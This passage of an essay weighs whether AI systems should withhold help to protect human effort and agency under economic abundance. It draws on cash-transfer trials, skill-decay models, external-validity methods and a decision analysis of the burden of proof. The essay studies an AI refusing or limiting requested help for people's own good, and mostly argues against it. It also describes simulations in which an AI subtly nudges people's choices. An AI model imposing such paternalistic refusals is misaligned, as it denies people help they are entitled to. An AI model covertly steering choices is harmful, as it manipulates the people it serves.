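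Using AI may also lower m directly. In three experiments with 651 people, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (*Made in the Image of the Creator?*, 2026) found that participants reported less intrinsic motivation for creative work done with AI than for work done alone. Participants also felt the work was less authentically theirs and reported more guilt, shame and disgust. This doesn't show that they came to enjoy unaided work less, but the paper cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that after using AI, people lost more motivation and became more bored than people who had relied on their own effort.

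The model also covers only one activity, and people can move their effort to another. Suppose the same person would rather play the cello, which earns nothing but has an m of 0.8, and suppose effort at either activity tires her equally. Without support, she puts all her effort into her job and never plays. She does the same with cash of T = 10, because another hour of work is still worth more to her than an hour of practice. When AI makes her job pointless, she plays the cello with an effort of 0.80. Her total effort has fallen by more than a third, but all of it now goes to the activity she prefers.

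### When less effort leads to less skill

Effort today also affects later skill. Suppose skill grows with use and decays without it, and a less skilled person earns less for the same effort. Cash lowers a person's effort from 1.28 to 1.00, so her skill declines. She then earns less per hour, has less reason to work, and loses more skill. Each drop is smaller than the one before, and if her skill is eventually proportional to her effort, her effort settles at 0.93.

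Without the cash, the slide would not happen. If her skill fell for some other reason, she would be poorer, and in this model her need for money would raise her effort by exactly as much as the lower pay reduced it.

Effort can fall much further when AI supplies the result, if people enjoy an activity less as they get worse at it. Effort first falls to 0.50. If her enjoyment, m, is proportional to her skill, effort then falls to 0.20, then to 0.08, and finally to zero. If only half of her enjoyment depends on skill, effort stops falling at 0.31. If none of it does, effort stays at 0.50, as it might for someone who enjoys singing however badly they sing.

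Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, study a related loop, between skill and reliance on AI. A learner hands some share of her tasks, p, to an AI. Her skill grows on the tasks she does herself and decays on the rest, at a relative rate Δ. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a learner who always delegates the same share ends up with a skill of

(1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

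With Δ = 2, someone who delegates 30 percent of her tasks settles at 0.54, which is lower than she could have reached but doesn't keep falling.

If she instead delegates more whenever the AI outperforms her, she ends up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and full delegation, depending on where she starts. When she and the AI both have a skill of 0.5, she recovers if she starts by delegating less than a third of her tasks and loses her skill completely if she starts by delegating more. With an AI of skill 0.8, the same learner would lose her skill if she started above 11 percent, and perhaps even if she started lower. As the AI approaches perfection, almost any initial delegation is enough to make her lose her skill.

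Huang and Vishnoi's learner cares only about how well the task turns out, so her m is zero and their result doesn't prove the withholding argument. They also show what can stop the decline in skill. If delegating a task carries a penalty of 0.25 in the model's units, a perfect AI is no more tempting than an AI of skill 0.5 with no penalty. They suggest the penalty could come from self-control or from a school that rewards practice. Enjoying the task should work the same way, because a person who likes doing it loses something by handing it over. Learners who study the AI's answers also keep some of their skill, even if they delegate everything.

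A little evidence suggests that relying on AI leads people to rely on it more. *The efficiency-gain illusion*, a 2026 paper on when people choose AI for simple tasks, found that people who had already used it chose it more often than people who had worked alone. Liu and colleagues suspect that each task people hand over makes handing over the next one more attractive. Neither study followed people long enough to show whether this reliance keeps growing or soon levels off.

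Lost skill can also make AI less useful to an employer. In the basic model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026), AI replaces some human effort and output rises. But when skill depends on past effort, a better AI can lower output in the long run because fewer people become highly skilled, even though people at any given skill level produce more with it. This is a serious problem as long as the work needs people, but lost skill would no longer reduce output if AI could do the job without human help. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that a more reliable AI reduces both the chance to practice a skill and the need for it.

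### Help that makes effort worth more

AI can also raise w, the reward for effort. If the person with cash of T = 10 could achieve twice as much in an hour, her effort would rise from 1.00 to 1.12, reversing about two fifths of the drop caused by the cash.

The same AI can make it more rewarding to work and more tempting not to. *Course design in the age of AI* (2026) models a student who can either do a task with AI's help or have the AI do it. If he works, what he produces is proportional to

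(qx)^η · s^(1 − η)

Here x is his effort, s is his skill, q is the quality of the AI, and η (eta) is how much the result depends on effort rather than skill. If he delegates, what he gets is proportional to q. Better AI therefore improves both options, and η determines which improves more.

When η is above two thirds, better AI raises the payoff from working by a larger factor than the payoff from delegating. At η = 0.8, an AI that is twice as good multiplies the payoff from working, after subtracting the strain of effort, by 2.5 and the payoff from delegating by 2. A student who works also puts in about 60 percent more effort than before. At η = 0.5, the payoff from working rises by a factor of only 1.6 while the payoff from delegating still doubles, so some students who used to do the task themselves will delegate it.

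AI can make effort more rewarding in at least three ways. It can teach people, like the undergraduates who learned about gene editing from ChatGPT. It can remove drudgery, for example by transcribing ten thousand pages of parish records so that a local historian can spend her evenings writing about the families in them. And it can let people take on projects they could not attempt alone, such as turning a story into a film without a crew.

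People can get very direct help and still feel that they did something themselves. *How does it feel to be helped using minimal cognitive assistance* describes people with traumatic brain injuries who were first asked questions to prompt their thinking, and were given instructions only when they were stuck. All of them needed instructions at some point. One participant, Mary, didn't know how to melt butter and was glad to be told, yet she felt that she had basically managed on her own.

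Money, too, can either support effort or replace it. The Kenyan villagers who opened shops used it to support their own work. A family that hires a cook uses it to avoid cooking, and a student can pay a stranger to write an essay. The effect on effort therefore depends on the kind of help, whether it comes as cash or from an AI. Help supports effort when it gives people the means to do something and the result still depends on what they do, but replaces effort when the result arrives whatever they do.

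Psychologists have long made a similar distinction. In Arie Nadler's terms, autonomous help gives people the tools to solve a problem, and dependent help gives them the solution. Tan, Li and colleagues (2022) used these terms in *Teach Me Fishing or Give Me the Fish*, a survey of 350 employees and their supervisors in China. Employees who got autonomous help from coworkers concentrated more on their tasks and performed better. Those who got dependent help worried more about how they looked to others and performed worse. But coworkers may hand solutions to people who are already struggling, so the survey can't show that the type of help caused the difference.

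*Here, Let Me Do It for You* (Sierksma and Brummelman, 2025) reports an experiment in which 619 Dutch children aged seven to nine worked on puzzles. The children were told that a researcher had looked at their answers and decided that they needed the correct answer, a hint or no help. In fact, the help was assigned at random. Children who got either kind of help felt less competent and liked the task less than those who got none. These effects were modest and about the same size for hints and answers, though the children disliked getting the answer more than getting a hint.

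None of the children had asked for help, so when they were given it, they learned that an adult thought they couldn't manage. Learning this may have discouraged them more than the help itself. A person who asks an AI for an answer isn't being told that they can't manage. But if the AI chose on its own to give them a hint instead, it would be judging their ability much as the researcher did, and it might discourage them too.

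### Whether the doing or the result matters

Replacing someone's effort is a loss only if the effort mattered to them. Few people would miss carrying water from a well, but some would miss baking their own bread. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could make people feel they were writing a great novel while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, partly because they want "to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them".

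Nozick also briefly imagined a "result machine", which produces in the world any result that its user would have produced. Unlimited AI help is closer to this second machine, because the novel would exist and other people could read it. Nozick was most disturbed by such machines' "living of our lives for us". That is a good reason to refuse a machine that does everything, but a weak one if the machine only does chores.

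Five examples show how the two kinds of help differ in practice:

| | What usually matters to the person | Help that replaces effort | Help that funds effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing a disease | The result | AI finds the drug | AI runs a researcher's simulations |
| Paying rent | The result | Someone else pays | A grant for tools or training |
| Writing a student's essay | The doing | AI writes it | AI points out a weak argument |
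| Coaching a runner | The doing | None: nobody can run for her | A training plan |
| Settling a quarrel | The result with a landlord, the doing with a sister | AI negotiates or writes the apology | AI explains how the other person may see it |

A school essay is the clearest case for having an AI hold back an answer, because nobody needs the essay after the teacher reads it, and its whole purpose is what the student learns by writing it. But a student who already writes well and needs three pages for a scholarship form may care only about the result.

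Most people pay rent just to have a place to live, but Kenzie, the OpenResearch participant who had felt guilty about not supporting herself, also cared about earning the money. A sister who receives an apology may likewise care who wrote it. Carson and colleagues cite research in which people felt guiltier when AI wrote their emotionally important messages, because it seemed dishonest to pass the words off as their own.

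People already sort tasks in roughly this way. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do them completely. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), the average was 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Only 15 percent of all answers were "the entire amount". People also described the help they wanted. In 77 percent of answers about scheduling appointments, they wanted the AI to carry out the task, while in 92 percent of answers about emotional distress, they wanted support or collaboration.

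The survey also asked how much people worried that life would become less fulfilling if AI did the task, which is fairly close to asking about m. People who worried more wanted less automation, but the link was weak. Each extra point of worry went with 0.08 points less automation, while each extra point of trust in the AI went with 0.47 points more. The participants had all used AI, most liked it, and they were imagining these situations, not living in them. If their answers are a good guide, people may hand over some activities they value simply because the AI is good at them.

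An AI couldn't rely on a fixed list of tasks to decide which kind of help to give. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), which summarizes a research workshop, gives parenting and art as examples of activities that people value for their own sake. It also compares some workers to sculptors, who want to shape the material themselves, and others in the same job to miners, who are happy to sift through a heap of it for something valuable. An AI that wrote the first draft would please the second group but take away something the first group values.

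Sometimes doing the work matters to one person while the result matters to many others. A biologist who has spent twenty years on a disease may badly want to find the cure herself. If an AI could find it this year and she would need ten more years, leaving it to her would protect something she values, but patients would die in the meantime.

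## Which findings carry over to an economy without paid work

Nobody has observed people living under abundance, so any claim about how they would behave must rest on evidence from other settings. Statisticians have worked out when findings from one setting hold in another, and their conditions help to sort the findings that still apply from those that don't.

### Moving a result from one place to another

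Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older. If the treatment affects people of a given age in the same way in both cities, the calculation is simple. The effect in New York is the average of the effects at each age, weighted by how common that age is in New York:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

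Here y is the outcome, do(x) means giving everyone the treatment x, and z is the circumstance that shapes people's response, in this case age. The asterisk marks New York, and Σ means adding up over all ages.

Suppose a cash trial in Los Angeles finds that people under 30 work two hours a week less and older people one hour less. If half the participants are under 30, the average fall is 1.5 hours. If only a fifth of people in New York are under 30, the formula gives an average fall of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 hours for New York.

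The formula works only if z itself drives the response. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. A New Yorker may be much older than someone in Los Angeles with the same skills, and so may react differently. Using "having no job" as z could mislead us in the same way, because jobless adults today are often poor and ashamed of not working, while those under abundance might be neither.

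The weights also have to change if the treatment changes the circumstance, as unlimited AI help would by pushing wages toward zero. Pearl and Bareinboim then weight each circumstance by how common it is after everyone has had the treatment.

### Why overlap fails

The formula requires a measured effect for every circumstance that occurs in the new place, a condition called overlap. If the Los Angeles trial had enrolled nobody over 30, the calculation for New York would lack a measured effect for people over 30.

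The circumstance that matters most for abundance is whether work pays. Work paid for practically everyone in the cash trials, but it would pay for almost nobody under abundance. The formula therefore gives almost all the weight to the effect on people for whom work doesn't pay, which the trials didn't measure.

More data from the same trials would not help us predict how people would respond to an economy without paid work. *Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang 2024) examines a Ugandan program that gave grants to groups of young adults who had applied for them. The grants raised vocational training by 337 hours per person. When Huang reweighted the participants to match the rest of northern Uganda in age, gender, education and assets, the estimate fell to 207 hours. But everyone in the trial had shown the initiative to fill out an application, and many other Ugandans would not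 have. Even a perfect measure of initiative couldn't correct for this, because the trial included nobody who lacked initiative. The size of the remaining error depends on how many people the trial left out and how differently they would respond, and a trial in today's economy leaves out everyone who would live under abundance.

Two of the experiments come closer to an economy without paid work, but both differ from it in important ways. Refugees in the camps were forbidden to work, but their work would still have had value. In the fraction experiments, effort went unrewarded for only 15 minutes.

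Before the payments began, Eva Vivalt, one of the economists who ran the OpenResearch trial, said in an interview that it was not "really a great test of what happens if people lose jobs" (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize*). To test that, researchers would need to fire people at random, and even then those people could look for another job.

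### Extending the trend

Extending the trend from the trials does not reliably fill the gap. The four largest American pilots had an average income elasticity of −0.18, meaning that employment fell by about 0.18 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. If abundance made people five times richer, two ordinary ways of extending that trend would give very different estimates of how much employment would fall.

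On a constant-elasticity curve, each further 1 percent of income has the same proportional effect, so multiplying income by 5 multiplies employment by 5^(−0.18), or 0.75, a fall of 25 percent. On a straight line, each extra dollar has the same effect, so the same 400 percent rise in income reduces employment by 400 × 0.18, or 72 percent. If 58 percent of people had jobs at the start, as in the OpenResearch trial, 43 percent would still be employed under the first assumption and 16 percent under the second.

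| Income compared with before | Fall in employment, curve | Fall in employment, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (OpenResearch) | 6% | 7% |
| 2 times | 12% | 18% |
| 5 times | 25% | 72% |
| 7 times | 30% | 108% (impossible) |

At the income OpenResearch tested, the two predictions differ by less than one percentage point of employment, far too little for a trial of 3,000 people to detect. We therefore can't tell from the pilots which prediction is right. The lottery winners who kept their jobs after winning millions give some reason to prefer the curve, but their jobs still existed. Both predictions assume that wages stay as they are, so neither describes abundance. Corinth and Mayhew, who calculated the elasticity, advise caution even in applying the pilots' results to a permanent, nationwide basic income in today's economy.

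Elasticities are easy to misuse in this way because they have no units and look as if they should hold anywhere. The RAND health insurance experiment found that people used somewhat less medical care when they paid a larger share of the cost. Deaton and Cartwright (2018) report that policy analysts came to treat the experiment's elasticity of −0.1 to −0.2 as a universal constant, although recent studies have failed to reproduce it.

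*Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) illustrates three other ways to deal with missing overlap. In its example, a clinic wants to know whether offering patients home test kits for sexually transmitted infections would lead more of them to get tested. A trial elsewhere included only men, but 57 percent of the clinic's patients are women. The clinic could limit its question to men, assume that women respond as men do, or combine the trial with a model of how women respond, based on other studies and expert opinion.

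Zivich and colleagues show that each of the first two options is equivalent to using a model in which the missing difference is exactly zero, even though both look more cautious. Someone who says that people would keep working under abundance because they kept working in the cash trials is making that assumption, usually without noticing.

The model of one person's effort in the previous section is an example of the third option. Its crucial assumption is easy to see because all its results depend on m, how much people value an activity apart from what it earns. But nobody can check the model's predictions about abundance, because there are no results from abundance to compare them with. Zivich and colleagues could test their approach because the original trial had included women, whom they had removed on purpose. They found that it worked well with a carefully chosen model.

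### What made the effect happen

Deaton and Cartwright point out that causes usually work only with help from other conditions, which they call support factors. A television left on overnight can burn down a house, but only if the wiring is faulty and there is something nearby to catch fire. They suggest that before using a result elsewhere, we ask which conditions produced it and whether the new setting will have them.

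Their example of a result that carries over to many countries is cash paid to parents if their children go to school and get vaccinated. For this to work, parents must want the money and not object strongly to schooling or vaccines. There must also be a school and a clinic within reach, with staff who turn up. The program has worked in many countries because they meet these conditions. It fails where there are no clinics, however well researchers ran the original trial.

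Without this step, a long record of success proves little. Deaton and Cartwright borrow an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, in which a chicken learns to expect food when the farmer comes each morning, but at Christmas he kills her. She needed to know why he was feeding her, and more mornings of being fed would not have shown her that. Likewise, we would learn little about abundance from a hundred more pilots in which people kept working, if they did so for the pay.

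*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) examines how well one study's results predict another's, using 635 papers on 20 kinds of development program, including unconditional cash. *Generalisability*, a chapter in an online guide to trial design, summarizes its findings. If we use one study to predict whether a similar program elsewhere will raise or lower an outcome, we will be right 61 percent of the time, not much better than a coin toss. A simple prediction of the size of the effect is likely to be off by about 249 percent.

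A few results were much more predictable. Vivalt's 2019 presentation of the research, which used preliminary figures, lists three whose direction could be predicted at least 90 percent of the time: the effects of bed nets on malaria, conditional cash on school enrollment, and text-message reminders on attendance. These effects probably hold across many settings because they depend on few conditions. For example, a bed net works wherever mosquitoes bite at night and people sleep under the net.

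The effect of cash on work depends on many conditions, and its direction already differs between today's economies. In the pooled studies from poorer countries, recipients worked more on average, while in the OpenResearch trial they worked less. If cash can have opposite effects in two places with paid work, we should be very careful about predicting its effect in an economy without it. More encouragingly, Vivalt found that results varied appreciably less once she accounted for the studies' characteristics, so knowing the conditions does help, as Deaton and Cartwright would expect.

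### Pilots and drug trials

*Guaranteed Income In The Wild* (Landry, 2024) is a review written for a research institute that supports guaranteed income. In it, Landry objects for two reasons to the common comparison of cash pilots to drug trials, in which a treatment that works on a small group is ready for everyone.

A permanent program for everyone would have effects that a short pilot can't. If a few hundred recipients work less, employers can easily replace them. If millions did, employers would probably have to raise wages, which would draw some people back to work. But under abundance, employers would use AI instead, so wages would not rise. A short pilot can also miss benefits. Landry quotes a review of research on children that found money mattered in studies where parents could expect the income to last many years.

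His other reason is that people disagree about what counts as success. Everyone wants a cancer drug to shrink tumors, but people differ on whether we should work as much as we do now. Landry notes that those who see basic income as an answer to a future without work may not care whether recipients work slightly less. Others would oppose the payments whatever the trials found. He cites three headlines about a single study, including one that cash left the poor worse off and another that it was critical to supporting families.

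### The findings and the conditions behind them

The table applies Deaton and Cartwright's question to the main cases. The last column gives the likely error in applying each finding directly to abundance.

| Case | Finding | Condition it relied on | Would abundance keep the condition? | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly cash in the United States and Germany: hours worked | Recipients worked about one to two hours a week less | Work still paid, and the money would stop | No | Understates the fall in paid work; unclear for other effort |
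| Alaska's dividend: employment | No measurable fall | The payment was small, and local businesses hired when customers spent more | No | Understates the fall in paid work |
| Winners of large lottery prizes: employment | Most kept working | Their jobs still existed | No | Overstates how many would have a job; the wish to work may remain |
| Kenyan villages: basic needs | Less hunger and depression | People lacked necessities, and the help let them get some | Yes, for anyone still in need when the help arrives | Probably understates the relief, because AI could supply much more |
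| Kenyan villages: business starts | About ten more businesses per village with a twelve-year promise | People lacked money to invest, and customers had unmet wants | No | Overstates business starts |
| Monthly cash in the United States: well-being | Most of the early gain had faded by the second year | People got used to a modest, temporary, often shared payment | Partly: people would still get used to things | Unclear |
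| Retirees: the value of choice | Those who felt forced out of work fared worse | People want a say in how they live, and work has status | The first probably; the second may fade | May overstate the harm of losing a job |
| Rohingya camps: work compared with cash | A job helped more than the same amount of cash | The family needed the pay, and the task seemed useful | Only if AI left useful tasks to people | Probably overstates the advantage of a paid job |
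| Marienthal in the 1930s: free time | People did less with more of it | They were poor, and others expected adults to work | Poverty no; the expectation may fade | Overstates the harm of joblessness |
| Gulf states: political dependency | Citizens had little say when subsidies were cut | One authority controlled the income | Depends on who controls the AI | Could go either way |
| Fraction and reading experiments: persistence | People solved fewer problems once the AI was gone, and may have given up sooner | Researchers chose the task and took the AI away | No | Overstates the loss of results; unclear for aims people choose themselves |

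The finding that relieving need makes people feel better is the safest to carry over. Eating helps a hungry person whether the food comes from a shop or an AI, and regardless of wages. This finding stops applying once people have enough.

The finding about choice is nearly as safe to carry over. Retirees who felt forced out were worse off partly because they had wanted to keep their jobs. We can conclude that people mind losing a choice they care about, but not that they will always care about the choice to keep a job. Someone who grew up without ever expecting a job might feel no loss at not having one, and might mind much more if an AI decided what they could study or where they could live.

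It is harder to predict whether the gains in well-being would still fade. People would probably get used to abundance as they get used to a raise. But a permanent supply for each person would be more like the German payments, which had a lasting benefit, than the American ones. Both groups also gained while most people around them did not. If everyone gained at once, any satisfaction from doing better than the neighbors would disappear.

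The errors about paid work all suggest that it would fall more than it did in the trials. This doesn't support the argument for withholding AI help, which depends on evidence that people would also stop pursuing things that earn nothing.

### How much the evidence should count

No percentage from any of these studies is a forecast for abundance, including the drop in solved fraction problems and the small drop in hours. Pearl and Bareinboim write that nothing can be transferred to a setting that is "drastically different" from the one studied, and the end of wages would be a drastic difference. A skeptic could go further and conclude that all this research is nearly irrelevant to abundance. Anyone who cites the cash trials to show that people would thrive without work, or the decline of Marienthal to show that they would fall apart, still has to explain why the finding would carry over.

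Two settings can differ drastically in one respect and hardly at all in another. Pearl and Bareinboim's method is to draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark the links that differ between the settings. Results that don't depend on a marked link can still carry over. AI would change what an hour of work earns, but it would not obviously change how children react to hunger or how adults react to being overruled.

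A trial can be useful even when its results don't carry over to another setting. Deaton and Cartwright point out that a single trial can refute a general claim, and the Kenyan trial refuted the claim that a guaranteed income always makes people passive. A defender of the withholding argument has to make a narrower claim, that people stop trying when effort no longer changes what they get. That may be true, but the cash trials never supported it, because effort changed what people got in all of them.

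The opposite view, that human motives are stable enough for the evidence to carry over, also has some merit. Conditional cash transfers work in so many countries largely because parents everywhere want money and most want their children to do well. Studies from very different places also suggest that people have reasons to work besides money. Refugees in Bangladesh gave up pay to keep a task they thought was useful, some American retirees volunteer for an hour or two a week, and many Swedish lottery winners went back to their jobs after a few weeks' leave.

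*Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) separates predicting the size of an effect from predicting only its direction, which requires weaker assumptions. A predicted direction is more believable if it holds up when researchers deliberately vary the people, the treatment, the outcome and the setting. The studies here weren't designed to do that, and researchers are less likely to study people who do nothing useful with their time. Still, the range of settings makes it fairly likely that many people would go on wanting to be useful without paid work.

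In all of these settings, people had grown up expecting to earn a living, and some useful tasks still needed a person. Abundance would change both conditions. A finding that holds across the settings is therefore good evidence about economies with paid work, but very little evidence about an economy without it.

A stable motive can also lead to different behavior when circumstances change. Given a guaranteed income, a mother who wants a better life for her family may open a shop if she lives in Siaya or leave a tiring job if she lives in Dallas, because her opportunities differ between the two places. Under abundance, wanting to be useful might lead people to coach children's football or care for a neighbor. The same wish might also lead them to do nothing, if an AI did those things better and everyone knew it.

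Growiec and colleagues note that unemployment in an automated economy would depend partly on whether some people are willing to work for any wage. Such people surely exist, as the refugees who were willing to work for nothing show. The evidence supports a prediction that many people would look for something worthwhile to do under abundance, but it doesn't show whether "many" means a third or nine tenths, or how long they would keep looking if they found nothing they were needed for.

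## Who must prove what before an AI withholds help

If the cash trials can't predict life under abundance, they can't be used to show that unlimited help would be harmless. But this doesn't strengthen the argument for withholding help, which starts from the claim that unlimited help lowers people's effort and agency. A gap in the evidence against that claim is not evidence for it, so anyone making the argument still needs evidence that the claim is true.

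The same gap also weakens the case for withholding help. Supporters can cite the fraction experiments and the idle men of Marienthal, but those findings come from economies with paid work too. With so little evidence on either side, much depends on who has the burden of proof, because the side with the duty to produce evidence loses the argument if the evidence is missing.

Courts set the burden of proof partly by how bad each mistake would be. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt because jailing an innocent person is so serious. Someone suing over an unpaid bill usually only has to show that their account is more likely true than not. We can also compare how bad it would be for an AI to wrongly give help with how bad it would be to wrongly refuse it.

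### Reasons to put the burden on the withholder

The suffering that help would relieve is happening now, and we can measure it, as researchers did with hunger in the Kenyan villages. The loss of agency is a prediction about an economy nobody has lived in. It seems fair to ask for evidence from anyone who would withhold help, and so let that suffering continue, to prevent a loss that may not happen.

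The people concerned have also asked for the help. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that adults may be coerced only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. He thought people usually know their own circumstances better than anyone who overrules them, so interference tends to go wrong.

Mill imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is certain to collapse and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the bystander should warn him and let him decide. Dependence on unlimited AI help is at most a risk, so on this view an AI should warn people about it and then give them the help they ask for.

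A supporter of withholding could answer that refusing to help is not using power over anyone. A baker who won't give bread away leaves her neighbors as free as they were before. This objection is fair against applying Mill's principle to every refusal, but it is less convincing when one supplier controls nearly all of the supply. If the only pharmacist in town won't sell painkillers because she thinks pain builds character, she controls her customers' lives almost as much as if she had outlawed the pills. She also refuses for the reason Mill rejected, which is that she thinks she knows better than her customers what is good for them.

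### Reasons to put the burden on the helper

Help could do damage that is slow to appear and hard to undo. For example, researchers found the extra disability claims among the Seattle and Denver families only by using decades of official records. If AI performed all surgery for forty years and people then wanted human surgeons again, there might be nobody left to train them.

In a joint statement in November, the European Commission's scientific advisers and its ethics group called for protecting human agency, and for stronger testing and safeguards where an AI deployment would be hard to reverse (DG Humana, *When advisers say AI must protect human agency*, 2026). Unlimited AI help for everyone could well be hard to reverse.

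People might also fail to notice the damage. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that people can lose control while still feeling in control, and that evolution has given us no reliable way to notice when this happens. The Kenyan villagers with a twelve-year income showed the opposite pattern, starting businesses while feeling slightly less in control.

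*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, a forum post that summarizes the paper, describes simulations of how this could happen. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four actions whose values drift at random but which are equally rewarding in the long run. An AI that knows the person's values perfectly recommends whichever action looks best and raises its value slightly, by one two-hundredth as much as the random drift. After 10,000 rounds, the person chooses the same action almost every time.

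Such a small nudge can matter because random changes mostly cancel out. If each random change has a size of 1, 10,000 of them typically add up to about 100, while the nudges, which always favor the same action, add up to 50. The simulated person also collected much more reward with the AI than without it, so the results gave no sign that anything was wrong. But a simulated person can't get bored or object, and if all four actions were equally good, settling on one is not clearly a loss.

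Dependent people might come to approve of their dependency. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one that people have adjusted to fit their situation. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Someone who could no longer write a letter without AI might sincerely say that writing letters was never worth the trouble. Their approval would be weak evidence that the change had been good for them.

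People adapt to hardship too. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have been poor all their lives often learn to want little and may say they are content. If an AI withheld help for a generation, people might come to praise the struggle because they had to live with it. So we can't trust people's later approval of either policy.

The idea of adapted preferences can also make the withholding argument impossible to test. If unhappy users count as evidence that help harms people, and happy users count as evidence that help has spoiled their judgment, no result could count in favor of help. Anyone who fears hidden dependency should therefore say in advance what would show that it is absent. Such evidence might include people giving up AI for a month without much trouble, sticking with long projects of their own, or noticing that they have lost a skill they care about and doing something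 about it, as the doctoral student Rismanchian did with his writing.

### Why a rule of caution doesn't settle it

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticized the kind of rule that would make an AI hold back until someone has shown that unlimited help is safe. Strong versions of the precautionary principle tell us to avoid anything that might cause serious harm. But doing nothing can also cause serious harm, so the principle forbids every option and seems to give clear advice only when we consider just one of the two risks. For example, regulators who delay a new drug for more tests protect some patients from side effects but leave others without a treatment.

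An AI faces the same kind of choice. Unlimited help might make people dependent, while withholding it would leave some people in pain and might do slower damage, such as leading people to put their energy into pleasing the AI instead of pursuing their own aims. Counting only irreversible harms doesn't settle the choice, since unlimited help could make a society lose a skill for good and withholding help could let someone die of an untreated infection.

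### How likely dependency would have to be

Since caution gives no answer, we can compare the expected costs instead. Suppose that withholding help is certain to cost 10 units of well-being, that dependency would cost 40, and that withholding would prevent it completely. If p is the probability that unlimited help causes dependency, the expected cost of helping is 40p. Withholding is better only if

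40p > 10, so p > 25%

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, and choosing it is a value judgment.

Not knowing how likely dependency is does not by itself justify withholding help, even though a fifty-fifty guess would exceed the 25 percent threshold. We are just as ignorant about the slow damage that withholding might do. If that damage would also mean a loss of 40 and we also call it fifty-fifty, each policy has an expected hidden loss of 20. These cancel out, leaving the known loss of 10 from withholding, so the AI should help. With these numbers, withholding is better only if dependency is more than 25 percentage points more likely than equally serious damage from withholding.

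The threshold also depends on whether people can recover. If they always notice the dependency and can undo 75 percent of its harm, the remaining harm is 10 instead of 40. The threshold then rises to 10/10, or 100 percent, so withholding help would be no better than giving it even if dependency were certain.

But people can't undo harm they don't notice. Let C be the cost of withholding, D the cost of dependency, r the share of the harm that people can undo, and q the chance that they notice it. Withholding is better if

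p > C / (D × (1 − qr))

The table gives the threshold for D = 40 and r = 75% at three levels of harm from withholding help. A harm of 1 might be a few minutes spent on a hint when the person wanted an answer, and a harm of 40 might be an untreated serious illness.

| Chance that people notice the harm | Withholding costs 1 | Withholding costs 10 | Withholding costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 10% | 100% (a tie at best) | Never better |
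| 50% | 4% | 40% | Never better |
| None | 2.5% | 25% | 100% (a tie at best) |

If we could never notice the harm, the middle threshold would fall back to 25 percent, where it was before we allowed for recovery. That would make withholding easier to justify, but it wouldn't make dependency more likely. Someone who argues that we wouldn't notice the harm has given a reason to lower q, but still needs separate evidence about p.

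These numbers also assume that withholding help works. If it prevented only half of the dependency, every threshold would double, so the 25 percent would become 50. Withholding help might not work at all, because giving people less help doesn't by itself make their effort more rewarding.

### Policies between giving everything and refusing

So far the comparison has been between full help and refusal, but an AI would have other options. Supporters of withholding help also claim that the AI has no better way to protect people's agency, so they have to show that refusal protects it better than those options too.

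The simplest alternative is to relieve suffering without conditions and to offer teaching when people care about doing the task themselves. This uses the table's columns separately. Giving a student a hint instead of an answer does little harm, so even a small risk to their skills could justify it, but no plausible risk justifies withholding medicine. In cases between these, such as writing a mother's eulogy, the AI can ask which kind of help the person wants.

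People could also choose their level of help in advance, when they are not tired or tempted. Ulysses did something similar when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens and ordered them not to untie him if he begged. A milder version already exists in the ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI launched in August, which Elgan (2026) describes in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*. It guides students who want help with schoolwork toward a solution instead of supplying one. A setting called Study Hours turns this mode on by default at times the teenager or a parent picks.

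If an adult sets such a limit, an AI that enforces it carries out that person's own decision, which fits Mill's principle much better than a limit the AI imposes. But the people most at risk may never set one, and a person's needs can change. A sensible limit might apply to help with essays but not to help in emergencies, and might take a day to cancel so that people don't cancel it on impulse.

Companies may also have little incentive to offer good limits. Elgan sees the teenage version as an admission that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful, and argues that the company leaves the harms in place for adults because they are profitable. That is a critic's interpretation, and many of the new restrictions concern subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. Still, a company that earns more when people rely on its product shouldn't be the only one to decide whether they rely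 on it too much.

A third option is to run trials in which adult volunteers spend several years with full help, full help with teaching, or help within limits they set themselves. All would get whatever food and medical care they needed, and anyone could leave. Like the cash pilots, such trials could miss changes in what a whole society expects of adults, and volunteers differ from other people. The trials would become more informative as paid work disappeared, because participants would then live in an economy closer to the one we want to study.

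Testing while helping can be better than either full help or refusal. Suppose the chance of dependency is 30 percent. With the original numbers, withholding help at once means a loss of 10 units and helping forever means an expected loss of 12, so withholding is slightly better. Now suppose the AI helps everyone while a trial runs. If help does cause dependency, the trial detects it after a tenth of the harm (4 units) has occurred, and the AI then withholds help, which adds a loss of 10. This total loss of 14 occurs only 30 percent of the time, so the expected loss is 4.2. Withholding at once would be better only if the trial missed more than about three quarters of such cases. This assumes that the trial raises no false alarms and that the remaining harm stops when the help does.

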